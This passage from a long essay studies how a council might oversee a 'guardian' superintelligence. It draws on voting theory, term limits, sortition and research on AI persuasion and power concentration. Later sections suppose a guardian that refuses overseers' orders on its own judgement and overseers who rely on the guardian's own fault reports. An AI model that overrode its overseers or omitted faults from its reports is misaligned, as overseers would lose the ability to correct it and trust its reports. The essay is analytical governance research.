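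Dahl also pointed to an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Participants imagine that a flu will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme would save 200 of them. The other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people choose the first. But if the experimenter describes the same programmes by how many people die, so that the first lets 400 die, most people choose the second. Sophisticated respondents changed their minds as often as naive ones. A guardian's overseers would face choices of this kind, usually without knowing the probabilities.

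Dahl's objection about virtue applies most directly to a self-appointing council. In a democracy, people delegate authority and can take it back. Under guardianship they give it up permanently and can recover it only by revolution. He added that no authoritarian regime had found a satisfactory way to identify, recruit and train guardians, or to remove those who turned out badly. He mentioned the Venetian republic but thought the conditions that made it possible were unlikely to return in the twentieth or twenty-first century. Even revolution might fail against overseers with an obedient guardian superintelligence.

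Dahl's argument is stronger against guardians than for the public. He acknowledged that some of his main points, such as Lord Acton's saying that power corrupts, were practical judgements and not proven laws. The specialists he criticized did get through the Cold War without a nuclear war, though nobody can say how much of that was luck. Elected control of the weapons was also partly a formality. Dahl quoted the officer who was in charge of the president's case of launch codes from Johnson's administration to Carter's, who said that no new president in that time received more than one memorandum about its contents and none could open it himself.

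According to Schaefer's *Dahl, Robert. Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1986), Dahl thought the main problem was a badly informed public, and he believed modern technology could fix that. van Buuren's later *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* is less hopeful. It compares different ideas of what nuclear strategy requires and concludes that none of them makes nuclear weapons sufficiently compatible with democracy. Secrecy can also hide harm to the people the weapons are supposed to protect. According to The Loop's *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons*, secrecy made it easier for French nuclear tests in Polynesia to poison thousands of civilians with radiation.

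### Condorcet's jury theorem

Dahl argued that experts are worse judges than they seem, and the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 gives a reason to think that crowds are better judges than they seem. The theorem concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter has the same chance p of being right, p is more than one half, and voters' errors are independent, then the majority's chance of being right increases with the number of voters and approaches certainty.

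The chance that a majority of n voters is right is the sum of

C(n, k) p<sup>k</sup> (1 − p)<sup>n−k</sup>

over every k greater than n/2, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. Take five experts who are each right 80 per cent of the time. The chance that exactly three are right is 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2², or 20.5 per cent. For exactly four it is 41.0 per cent, and for all five 32.8 per cent. Together these come to about 94 per cent.

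If 1,001 citizens are each right only 55 per cent of the time, about 551 of them vote correctly on average, and the number rarely falls below 501. The majority is right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, so the crowd beats the experts. But a large group magnifies whatever tendency its members have, so if each citizen is right 45 per cent of the time, the majority is right less than 0.1 per cent of the time.

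The assumption of independence is the weakest part. Voters who never speak to one another may still rely on the same evidence and assumptions, so secret ballots do not guarantee independence (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021)). Suppose a widely shared assumption is false in one case out of five. Each expert is right 95 per cent of the time when it is true and 20 per cent when it is false, which still averages 80 per cent. Each citizen is right 60 per cent of the time when it is true and 35 per cent when it is false, which still averages 55 per cent.

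| Group | Each member right | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five experts | 80% | 94% | 81% |
| 1,001 citizens | 55% | over 99.9% | 80% |

The five experts now do hardly better than one of them would alone, and the crowd loses its advantage. Adding a million more citizens would not help, because nearly all their errors come from the one case in five where the evidence misleads most of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concludes that huge groups are not infallible, though larger groups may still do better than smaller ones. For an oversight body, having members who had learned from different sources would matter more than having twelve members instead of five.

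The theorem also leaves out what voters want and counts only whether each vote is right or wrong. Suppose the five experts are asked whether the danger has passed and the council should dissolve, and the correct answer is yes. A majority of them will see this 94 per cent of the time, but if they all want to keep their seats, they may vote no every time.

A public vote has some protection against this problem, because the voters are the people whose interests are at stake. Suppose a policy would benefit 60 per cent of the public and harm the rest, and everybody votes selfishly but has only a 55 per cent chance of correctly judging whether the policy would benefit them. The expected vote for the policy is 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.45, or 51 per cent. With 10,001 voters drawn at random, the policy wins about 98 per cent of the time. So selfish and poorly informed voters can still choose what benefits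 most of them, but the vote does not protect the other 40 per cent.

### Landemore and her critics

In *Democratic Reason* (2013), the political theorist Hélène Landemore gives a different reason to include many people. She argues that a larger and more varied group brings more ways of thinking to a problem, which can matter more than each member's ability. People with little formal education may also know things about their own lives that no course would teach.

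She relies partly on a computer model by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page (2004). In it, simulated problem-solvers, each with its own search rules, looked for the highest value on a circle of numbers. A randomly chosen group often did better than a group of the best individual performers, because the best had similar rules and got stuck in the same places. The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem accompanying the model is trivial once stated correctly and has little bearing on real groups. The idea that similar experts make similar mistakes does not depend on the theorem, but how much diversity is worth in practice is still an open question.

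Brennan's more practical objection is that voters have little reason to study the issues, however much they care about the result, because one vote almost never decides an election. If voters also share false beliefs, their errors will not cancel out. This is a strong objection to asking billions of people to vote on technical questions about a guardian, but it is weaker against smaller groups whose members have time to learn and whose votes matter, such as the citizens' assemblies that Landemore favours.

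### Proposals and polls on public control of AI

Most attempts to involve the public in decisions about advanced AI have been consultations. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that it had asked about a thousand people around the world how its models should behave. It compared their answers with its own written rules and changed some of the rules. But the company chose the questions and decided which answers to adopt, so the public could only advise.

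In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the risks of AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Under these terms, neither experts nor the public could approve the technology alone. The statement did not explain how to measure public support or who would control the system afterwards.

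In the institute's poll of 2,000 American adults, 64 per cent said superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 per cent favoured fast development with little regulation. The institute has a position to promote, but other surveys also suggest that people want more say. The Pew Research Center reported in April 2025 that 55 per cent of American adults wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives, as did 57 per cent of the AI experts it surveyed. In the same research, 62 per cent of adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 per cent had little or none in companies to develop it responsibly. People who distrust both might support an independent council of experts or might distrust it as well.

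Inoue prefers a world in which many AI systems, people and organizations depend on one another, and compares it to rule by the many. She admits that how to bring it about is still an urgent, unsolved question. A guardian that blocked every rival AI would rule out such a world from the start.

Founders who wanted both competence and public control could try to divide the work. The public, or representatives it could dismiss, would decide how much surveillance to accept and which risks were worth taking, and experts would advise on how to carry out those decisions. Dahl's examples show why this division would be hard to maintain. Whether it is right to shut down a guardian depends on how likely it is to fail, and experts would supply that estimate, so the public's representatives would still need rival experts to check it.

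## Term limits, rotation and selection by lot

Experts and representatives of the public could both become entrenched on an oversight body, so its founders might write rules to prevent it. A term limit caps how long anyone may hold a seat, so that overseers do not come to see it as their property, as Michels thought long-serving delegates did. Rotation moves people between posts before they can form profitable friendships. Sortition, or selection by lot, stops incumbents from choosing their successors. Term limits are the most familiar of these rules, but on their own they can speed up the formation of the closed group they are meant to prevent.

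### Six-year terms chosen by incumbents

Suppose the council of twelve is still split seven to five over whether the guardian should block every rival AI, but each member now serves a single six-year term. One term ends every six months, and the remaining members choose the replacement by majority vote. The majority can still fill every vacancy with an ally, so after six years all the founders have left and its allies hold all twelve seats. When members left at random after an average of 18 years, the majority took about 41 years to gain every seat.

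Renewable terms would not help, because the majority could reappoint its own members and drop the five as their terms ended. Anthropic's trustees already face such a vote every year, so a trustee who often disagreed with the others could soon lose the seat.

Term limits are more useful when an outsider chooses the successors. In the earlier example, where members leave at random, eight or nine of the twelve founding members would still be there after six years, and an outside appointer could have filled only four vacancies. With six-year terms, the appointer would have filled all twelve seats.

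### What term limits changed in American states

Twenty-one US states adopted term limits for their legislators in the early 1990s. Supporters hoped to replace career politicians with a wider range of citizens. Niemi and Rulison (2011) reviewed the research on the fifteen states where limits of six to twelve years were still in force in *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures*. Turnover rose, sometimes sharply. In 1998, 60 per cent of Michigan's lower house members were new.

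Carey, Niemi and colleagues (2006), in *The effects of term limits on state legislatures*, surveyed legislators in all fifty states in 2002 and found that term limits had virtually no effect on the kinds of people who won office, in either demographics or ideology. According to Niemi and Rulison, the replacements had at least as much experience of elected office as legislators elsewhere, and they usually looked for another political post when they reached the limit. Elections did not become more competitive. Strong challengers often waited for incumbents to be forced out instead of running against them.

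Term limits did not bring in different kinds of people in any of these states, even though voters chose the replacements. A council that chose its own successors would have even less reason to expect term limits to change who serves.

Incumbents also try to loosen term limits. In 1993 New York City's voters limited the mayor, the city council and other officials to two four-year terms, and in 1996 they rejected a proposal to allow three. In 2008, with Mayor Michael Bloomberg near the end of his second term, the council voted 29 to 22 to allow a third anyway. Voters restored the two-term limit in 2010 by about three to one, but the measure exempted officials already in office. The Soviet officials who abolished Khrushchev's quota were also deciding on their own jobs. New Yorkers could overrule their council, and a limit on overseers would need a similar protection, such as a rule that only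 an outside body could amend it.

### Rotation and the price of a favour

An overseer who deals with the same laboratory for years can trade favours with it. In 1998 the German federal government ordered regular rotation of officials in sensitive posts to discourage such exchanges. *Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999) tested the idea on students in Bonn.

Half the students played firms and half played officials. The instructions never mentioned bribery. In each of 30 rounds, a firm could offer an official up to 9 talers, the experiment's currency, for a fee of 2. If the official accepted, she received three times the amount offered. She then made either an honest decision, worth 36 talers to each of them, or a crooked one, worth 56 to the firm and 30 to her. The crooked decision cost each of the 16 other people in the session 3 talers. Every accepted bribe carried a 0.3 per cent chance that both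 players would lose all their earnings from the game.

If a firm pays 6 talers, the official receives 18. She ends the round with 48 talers if she returns the favour and 54 if she keeps the money and decides honestly. If she expects to meet the same firm in the next round, she has a reason to return the favour, because another bribe may depend on it, but if she expects a different firm, her only reason is a sense of obligation.

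In one version of the experiment, each firm kept the same official throughout. In the other, the pairs changed at random every round.

| | Same pairs | Changing pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average offer per round | 2.93 talers | 1.65 talers |
| Crooked decisions | 43% | 14% |

Officials in the changing pairs were also less likely to return the favour when a firm offered a bribe. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) found the same pattern in both countries. *Committed to reciprocate on a bribe or blow the whistle* (2020) reports that rotation did not reduce the share of firms offering bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer bad decisions as a result.

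These experiments leave out the drawbacks of rotation, which Abbink points out include retraining and officials' unfamiliarity with their new work. Abbink's result may also depend on the students in changing pairs not knowing that they kept meeting the same three partners. Twelve overseers and five laboratories would know they would soon meet again, so a laboratory could reward an overseer later, or do a favour for a colleague. Rotation would probably work better for the guardian's inspectors if there were hundreds of them.

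### Lots in Athens and Venice

Classical Athens combined lots, short terms and rotation. Each year the city chose a council of 500 by lot, 50 from each of ten tribes. The council met every day except festivals and prepared business for an assembly open to all citizens. Each tribe's fifty ran the council's daily affairs for a tenth of the year and drew lots every day for a new chairman. Nobody could serve on the council more than twice in his life, so over thirty years at least 7,500 different men must have sat on it.

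Women, slaves and foreigners could not serve, but among citizens the arrangement made it very hard for a clique to keep control of the council. In *Democracy and Knowledge* (2008), the classicist Josiah Ober argued that Athens outperformed its more hierarchical rivals, and that its success counts against Michels's iron law. Athens did, however, elect its generals, who could serve any number of times.

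From 1268 until 1797, Venice used lots in the ten-round election of its doge, who was chosen for life from a closed aristocracy.

| Round | Result | How |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 members of the Great Council | Lot |
| 2 | 9 of the 30 | Lot |
| 3 | 40 nominees | At least 7 votes of 9 |
| 4 | 12 of the 40 | Lot |
| 5 | 25 nominees | At least 9 votes of 12 |
| 6 | 9 of the 25 | Lot |
| 7 | 45 nominees | At least 7 votes of 9 |
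| 8 | 11 of the 45 | Lot |
| 9 | 41 electors | At least 9 votes of 11 |
| 10 | The doge | At least 25 votes of 41 |

The lots made it hard to know in advance whom to bribe, while the votes gave popular candidates a better chance. No family could have two members on the same committee. The voters stayed shut in a wing of the doge's palace, with boarded windows, until they finished.

Molinari (2019), in *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge*, separates the effects of lots and voting by using a simpler version of the Venetian procedure, with one drawing of lots and one vote. Suppose 40 per cent of a large assembly belongs to one faction. If everyone votes and a simple majority decides, that faction always loses. If nine people are chosen by lot and five votes are enough, the faction wins about 27 per cent of the time, because it can get at least five of the nine places by luck.

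Requiring seven of the nine votes raises the minority's chance of getting its way to about 36 per cent. This assumes that the two sides bargain when neither has seven votes, and that each side's chance of success then equals its share of the committee. Molinari proves that a minority's chance never exceeds its share of the assembly, here 40 per cent, so these rules protect a minority without giving it an advantage over the majority.

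Selection by lot also changes what a briber can buy. Mowbray and Gollmann (2007), in *Electing the Doge of Venice*, modelled all ten rounds of the election with two factions. By their formula, a faction would need to control about 77 per cent of a large electorate to have a 90 per cent chance of installing its candidate, whereas just over half would guarantee victory in an ordinary majority vote. However, a faction controlling 30 per cent would have about a 19 per cent chance, compared with none in an ordinary vote. A guardian's founders would have to decide whether they feared a large faction more than a small one.

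The procedure did much less to open the office to newcomers. Mowbray and Gollmann count 532 families that sat on the Great Council at some point between 1297 and 1797. Families with a seat in 1297 supplied 70 of the 75 doges chosen by this method. The lots drew only from the Great Council, and older families may also have had more members and better connections in the rounds that used votes. Genoa's constitution of 1528 also mixed lots with votes, to give 28 groups of nobles equal representation. Molinari simulated the Genoese system in *Much ado about nothing* and found it heavily biased.

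### How many of the twelve seats to fill by lot

Suppose an oversight body has twelve seats and needs seven votes to pass a motion. Its founders fill six seats by lot from a large pool of qualified people who are evenly split over blocking rival AIs, and a faction that favours blocking chooses the other six members. The faction then needs only one ally among those drawn by lot, and the chance that all six oppose it is 1 in 64.

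| Seats the faction chooses | Seats filled by lot | Faction has a majority | Six to six | Opponents have a majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| 4 | 8 | 86% | 11% | 4% |
| 2 | 10 | 62% | 21% | 17% |
| 0 | 12 | 39% | 23% | 39% |

Filling half the seats by lot therefore changes almost nothing. The majority column also understates the faction's strength, because a tie leaves the standing instruction in force. If the guardian already blocks rival AIs, the ban survives unless its opponents hold seven seats. Even when every seat is filled by lot, the ban survives about 61 per cent of the time.

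Term limits make these odds matter much more, because they force new draws. Suppose every member is replaced within six years, and we look at the council only every six years, so that we see ten different councils over sixty years. If the faction chooses four members each time, the chance that its opponents have a majority in none of the ten is about 70 per cent. If it chooses two, the chance is about 15 per cent, and if it chooses none, it is less than 1 per cent. If it chooses six, its opponents can never win a majority.

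All these figures assume an evenly divided pool. In the earlier example of a technical test, three-quarters of those who passed supported blocking. If all twelve members were drawn by lot from that group, supporters would have a majority about 95 per cent of the time, almost as often as if they had picked six members themselves. Whoever decides who is eligible for the draw can therefore largely determine the outcome in advance.

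### Citizens' assemblies and their algorithms

Even a fair draw can give a lopsided result with only twelve seats. If the pool is evenly divided, one side or the other gets at least nine seats about 15 per cent of the time. Organizers of citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected members of the public study an issue and make recommendations, have worked on a similar problem. *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) reports that more than 40 organizations in over 25 countries run such assemblies.

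Most people who receive an invitation do not volunteer, and those who do are not typical, so organizers cannot simply draw names from the population. Instead, they ask volunteers about features such as age, sex and education, and an algorithm picks a panel that meets quotas for each feature. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) describes the procedure.

Quotas make individual chances unequal. Suppose 800 graduates and 200 non-graduates volunteer, and the panel needs 50 of each. A graduate has a 1 in 16 chance of a place and a non-graduate has a 1 in 4 chance. A graduate who hid his degree would quadruple his chance, and people would have strong reasons to lie to get onto a council that governed a guardian. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) calls making the chances as equal as possible a core principle of sortition, although a skewed pool rules out exact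 equality. It also addresses dropouts after selection, which can leave a balanced panel unbalanced.

Early selection algorithms did not control each volunteer's chance of being chosen. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) found that they could give some volunteers a very low chance because of an unusual combination of features. A panel might meet its quotas for women and for young people but include hardly any young women. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) proposes choosing with equal probability among all the panels that meet the quotas. That would suit an oversight body, because the harder it is to predict the members, the harder it is to influence them beforehand.

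Assemblies in Ireland considered same-sex marriage and abortion, and their recommendations led to referendums that changed the constitution. Such assemblies show that ordinary people can deal with difficult questions, but most have only advisory power and dissolve afterwards, so they provide little evidence of how people would behave with lasting power. The permanent assemblies in Brussels, Paris and the German-speaking region of Belgium may eventually provide better evidence.

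### Who gains when members keep changing

The main objection to all three devices is that they remove people just as they learn the job, so power passes to whoever stays. Evidence from American states with term limits partly supports this. Niemi and Rulison report that legislators and close observers in these states attribute more influence to governors and civil servants than their counterparts elsewhere do, and that inexperienced legislators supervise agencies less. Carey and colleagues' 2002 survey also found that the executive gained influence while party leaders and committee chairs lost it. An earlier book, Carey, Niemi and Powell's *Term Limits in State Legislatures*, suggests that legislative staff may gain influence too.

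Most of these findings rest on what people told researchers about influence, which is hard to measure directly. Hardwick (2024), in *Limiting More Than Terms?*, surveyed the heads of state agencies and found no sign that term limits changed how often they interacted with legislators, so the shift in influence may come more from what legislators know than from how often they deal with officials.

Term limits make new legislators more reliant on lobbyists for information, but they also break up lobbyists' friendships with powerful veterans. Strickland and Crosson found that states with term limits have less multi-client lobbying, a practice they think depends on lasting relationships with lawmakers. But the Citizens Research Council of Michigan's *Evaluating the Effects of Term Limits on the Michigan Legislature* concluded that limits there had failed to end cosy relationships between legislators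 and lobbyists. Niemi and Rulison found no clear evidence that legislatures with term limits pass better or worse laws, though they do supervise the governor's budget less closely.

Student unions are a more extreme case. Titus Gregory, who studied them in Canada, pointed out in 2010 that between a quarter and a half of a union's members leave every year, so its elected officers depend on permanent staff for institutional memory and guidance. He thought unions could still resist oligarchy if they had engaged students, independent student media, freedom of information and an unbiased body to run elections.

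On a council with staggered six-year terms, members would have three years' experience on average. Its engineers and contractors might have twenty, and an AI adviser could have a complete record of every meeting since the council began. In 80,000 Hours' fictional Oversight Council, the company that supplied the AI advisers gained control over members who were not newcomers, and amateurs drawn by lot could be easier to manage. Power would then have moved from one entrenched group to another that is less visible to the public.

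State legislatures responded to term limits by hiring more experienced staff and training new members. Niemi and Rulison think this has reduced the damage somewhat. But if staff are gaining power, hiring more experienced ones could make the problem worse. The founders might therefore limit the terms of senior staff too, and have rival advisers report to the council separately.

Founders could also choose longer terms. The Citizens Research Council blamed Michigan's troubles on having the shortest and strictest limits of any state, not on term limits themselves. A single twelve-year term would double the overseers' average experience to six years and still open one seat every year. But overseers would still be tempted to look ahead to their next job. American legislators who reached their limit usually sought another political office, and overseers might hope to work for laboratories they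 had licensed. SIEPR's *State elections, policy choices, and accountability* also warns that legislators who cannot run again may neglect their duties. Founders could ban such jobs and pay former overseers a generous pension, but former overseers might still informally influence their successors.

Perhaps the best answer to the loss of expertise is to choose by lot the people who appoint the overseers, as Venice did. A panel drawn from the public could question the candidates who had passed an outside test, appoint one and then dissolve. Its members would have to judge people, as jurors already do, but not run the guardian. The overseers could be experts, but none would owe their seat to a colleague. They could not court the panel in advance, because nobody would know its members until the draw. They might still influence the choice if they or their staff wrote the panel's briefing, so the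 founders would have to give that job to somebody else and let critics of the candidates speak.

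## Whether advanced AI strengthens or weakens these tendencies

Founders can set rules about who serves on an oversight body and for how long, but advanced AI could change how well those rules work. The party leaders Michels studied kept their positions through knowledge, control of communication and political skill. AI could spread all three among outsiders, or it could give incumbents a greater advantage in them than those party leaders had.

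### Knowledge

In 1906, a German worker who doubted a socialist deputy's account of a tax bill had little time or training to check it. A worker today could ask a chatbot to explain the bill and list the objections to it. A new overseer could ask an AI system to go through a technical report line by line, which would shorten the years of learning that make incumbents hard to replace.

This helps outsiders only if their AI is about as good as the incumbents'. 80,000 Hours notes that companies already use some models without releasing them, and that access to the best models could become very limited if they grow more dangerous or competition weakens. A guardian superintelligence would probably meet both conditions, since it would be dangerous in the wrong hands and would prevent anyone else from building its equal.

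Overseers could lose knowledge too. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) argues that governments that automate administrative work may erode their own staff's expertise. AI-based decisions then become harder to change or reverse, even when the systems do badly or the public's values shift. By the same reasoning, if a council let the guardian diagnose its own faults for twenty years, it might have nobody left who could diagnose them. The overseers would still know more than the public about what the guardian had reported, but they would not know whether the reports were true.

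### Control of communication

The SPD's leaders controlled the party newspapers. People who get their news and advice from AI systems similarly depend on whoever trains those systems. 80,000 Hours worries that AI advisers could subtly favour the companies that built them, perhaps only because nobody checked how the training might skew their advice.

*Polarization by Design* (2025) models what a ruling elite might do with cheaper persuasion. The elite needs majority support for each policy and has to pay to change people's minds. Because it doesn't know which policy it will want next, it gains from keeping the public almost evenly split, so that a little persuasion can produce a majority for either side. Cheaper persuasion moves a society with one elite toward that split faster. If two elites take turns in power, each has some reason to avoid dividing the public, since a divided public is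 also easy for its rival to win over.

Overseers who chose their own successors would not need a majority, so they would have less reason to do this. The model fits better if the public could dismiss the council by referendum. The council would not have to be popular then, as long as it kept public opinion close enough to evenly split that it could win any vote.

### Political skill

There is now good evidence that AI can be more persuasive than professionals. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

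| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours each, and they could earn bonuses. After another eight hours with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them, they shifted opinion by 9.7 points, still 4.1 points less than the AI did.

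The AI was more persuasive mainly because it said more. It averaged 294 words a reply and answered almost at once, while a debater wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Those limits cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were misinforming them.

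In another experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more on average, and those who had talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more.

These effects mostly faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on the policy questions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving. The participants were also paid volunteers, and a busy voter might not stay for 14 minutes.

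If these results hold outside the experiments, political skill will no longer be scarce, because a small group of critics with a good model could argue better than the most experienced official. But control of communication would then matter more, because a persuader whose effect fades within months has to reach people repeatedly, which is easier for an incumbent who already owns the channel. Hackenburg and colleagues add that even if everyone could use the best systems, the companies that built them could decide which positions the systems argue for.

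Overseers could persuade others, but they could also be persuaded themselves. A council that relied on AI advisers might be wise to limit them to short, slow replies, although it would then learn less from them.

### Rulers who need fewer people

Even a leader who wins every argument needs other people to carry out decisions, but AI may reduce the number needed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, notes that even dictators rely on a coalition of supporters who run the state and can abandon a leader they dislike. It lists loyal automated militaries and bureaucracies among the ways AI could concentrate power.

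*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies the argument to whole populations. States have needed their people's taxes, work and military service, which gave even self-interested rulers a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Officials and soldiers could also refuse an order. If AI did most of the work, it would also generate most of the tax revenue, and rulers would lose much of their reason to care how people fared. The paper compares this situation to that of states that live on oil income, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens. 80,000 Hours adds that if AI made everything else change very fast, elections might continue but come too seldom to matter much.

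In the earlier example, a leader can spend $1,000 either on a public good worth $20 to each person or on cash for her supporters. If she needs the support of 200 officials and officers, each would get $5, so they prefer the public good. If AI takes over nine-tenths of their work and she needs only 20, each would get $50, so they prefer the cash and the public gets nothing.

In 2023, OpenAI's employees made a board decision unworkable. Advanced AI would leave a council's staff and contractors less able to do the same, though a council of twelve would still need seven votes to make a decision.

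*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models an elite that controls the AI's essential inputs, including computing power. In the model, this leverage keeps the elite better off than it was before AI until the AI is almost independent, even if the AI is not aligned with the elite. Everyone else lacks that protection. If overseers controlled the guardian's hardware, the people with authority to correct it might be the last to suffer from its mistakes.

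Power may not shift this far. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so good institutions may survive a new source of income if they exist before it arrives. 80,000 Hours notes that AI may be less powerful than its developers expect, and that people who have influence now, such as voters and journalists, will fight to keep it. Rulers might also hesitate to rely on AI systems they suspect are misaligned, though this restraint would disappear if everyone believed the guardian was aligned.

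### What AI company staff can still withhold

In 2026, AI companies still needed their researchers, and some researchers tried to influence how fast the technology advanced. In July, 1,171 employees of the companies building the most advanced systems signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately pace automated AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's founders signed it.

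The employees' call for a slowdown is weak evidence that staff can make a company do something it doesn't want to do. The signatories addressed the government and did not threaten to stop work. OpenAI and Anthropic responded favourably, according to Gold's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports that hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI urged their companies to keep refusing Pentagon demands to use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight. A company that had automated most of its jobs would have fewer employees to object.

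Pressure grew in September after Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic with a public warning. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that some AI workers urged top executives to pause development until there were proper safeguards. Within days Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and Amodei published his essay calling for slower progress. But both companies were also planning share offerings, feared that an agreement between them might raise antitrust concerns, and faced competition from China, so it's hard to tell how much the staff's views influenced these decisions.

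The signatories' leverage comes from work that their employers may soon automate. In their statement, the signatories warn that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If that happens, the few people still able to maintain or stop the systems might each have more leverage than any researcher has now. Kaire's work on dictatorships suggests that a small group would also find it easier to act together. They would have little reason to use that leverage on behalf of anyone else.

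### Making a ruling group's aims permanent

Human dictators die, but 80,000 Hours argues that a government run by AI systems could preserve a leader's values permanently. If it ruled the whole world, no foreign rival could overthrow it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes the broader danger of value lock-in, which would freeze today's moral and political views before people had time to improve them. The Romans, for example, accepted slavery, and a guardian superintelligence with their values might have enforced it indefinitely.

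Permanence would have some advantages. If the founders' purpose was good and the guardian held to it, later overseers could not quietly abandon it for their own comfort, as Soviet officials did. 80,000 Hours also considers whether rulers who were certain of keeping power would have less reason to silence or torture their opponents, though it doesn't find this very persuasive.

But the argument for permanence assumes that AI systems would keep the same goals through every repair, upgrade and replacement, and Goertzel doubted that anyone knew how to ensure this. Competition between systems could also change which goals survive. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* simulates AI variants that differ in how well they are aligned. Variants spread if they achieve more of their goals for their level of capability, after subtracting any sanctions that highly aligned variants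 impose on them. The faster this selection works, the sooner people become worse off on average than they were before AI, and without sanctions this happens even sooner. A dictator's values might not survive such competition any better than the public's would.

A third doubt is that institutions are bad at noticing their own decay. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that an AI's superior analysis would not solve this if the decay affected its own objective. Even a stable goal would need interpreting. An instruction to prevent pandemics, for example, does not specify how many laboratories to close, and the answer could change completely over two centuries while the wording stayed the same.

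These objections make permanence less certain, but they do not imply that people would regain control. A regime whose AI drifted from its founders' aims could be just as hard to remove as one whose AI kept to them.

### How AI could help outsiders

AI could make it much easier to monitor officials. An AI system that read every record could greatly increase the chance of catching an overseer who misreported the guardian's performance, so a much smaller penalty would deter her. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI officials that people could control would not take bribes or build their own power bases. Officials under that control would also not refuse an order out of conviction. Easier monitoring therefore helps the public only if somebody other than the council receives the results and can act on them.

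AI could also help ordinary people do an overseer's job. Members drawn by lot could question AI advisers from several suppliers, so that no single company controlled what they heard. An outside body would still need to test the advisers first. In the persuasion study, some models made more accurate claims than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, but the participants were poor at telling the difference.

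Michels thought large organizations needed delegates because ten thousand people could not settle their affairs in one meeting. AI might weaken that argument. A 14-minute conversation with each of a million people would take about 233,000 hours, a year's work for more than a hundred full-time staff, but many copies of an AI system could hold the conversations in a day. 80,000 Hours suggests that AI could make more direct democracy possible by making it easier to combine people's preferences. According to Rost, researchers have found that a set of principles written through public deliberation can guide an AI system's behaviour as effectively as one written by experts. But whoever summarized the conversations would have considerable power, so several groups would have to be able to check the summary against the originals.

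The most direct safeguard would be a guardian that refused to serve its overseers' private interests. 80,000 Hours proposes training AI systems to follow the law and auditing them for hidden loyalties. Founders could also forbid the guardian to spy on the council's critics or help members extend their terms. It would then refuse improper orders, as officials and soldiers have sometimes done.

This safeguard conflicts with the overseers' power to correct the guardian, since they could use that power to remove the prohibition. Founders could require an outside body to approve any change to the prohibition. They would also have to ensure that the guardian never resisted shutdown, because a machine able to reject a corrupt instruction could also reject a legitimate one.

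Even then, the rule would work better against corruption than against self-deception. An overseer who wanted to spy on a critic for personal advantage would plainly be breaking it, but one who sincerely believed that the critic's laboratory was dangerous would be asking the guardian to do its job. To refuse, the guardian would have to trust its own judgement of the danger over the overseer's, and the more often it did so, the less control the overseers would have.

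### When separate checks fail together

Rost gives a reason to doubt that more safeguards would be enough. Existing institutions often have several independent checks. A central bank may explain its reasoning poorly, but legislators can still question its governor, see whether inflation is on target and replace the bank's leaders. These checks all depend on people being able to judge the bank's performance for themselves. Political theorists have rarely had to state this assumption because it has always held.

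He then considers an AI close to a guardian, a superintelligence with a limited task such as monitoring threats to human survival. People could override it and would periodically decide whether to renew its authority, and he assumes that it at least tries to do what it should. Citizens need to understand its reasons to accept its authority as legitimate, officials need to evaluate its performance to hold it accountable, and those affected need to recognize a bad decision to contest it. If nobody can follow its reasoning, they can do none of these things.

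Suppose three oversight bodies each miss one in five of a guardian's serious faults. If they investigate independently, all three will miss 0.8 per cent of the faults. If they all rely on the guardian's own report, and the report omits one fault in five, all three will miss 20 per cent, and adding a fourth body that relies on the same report would not help.

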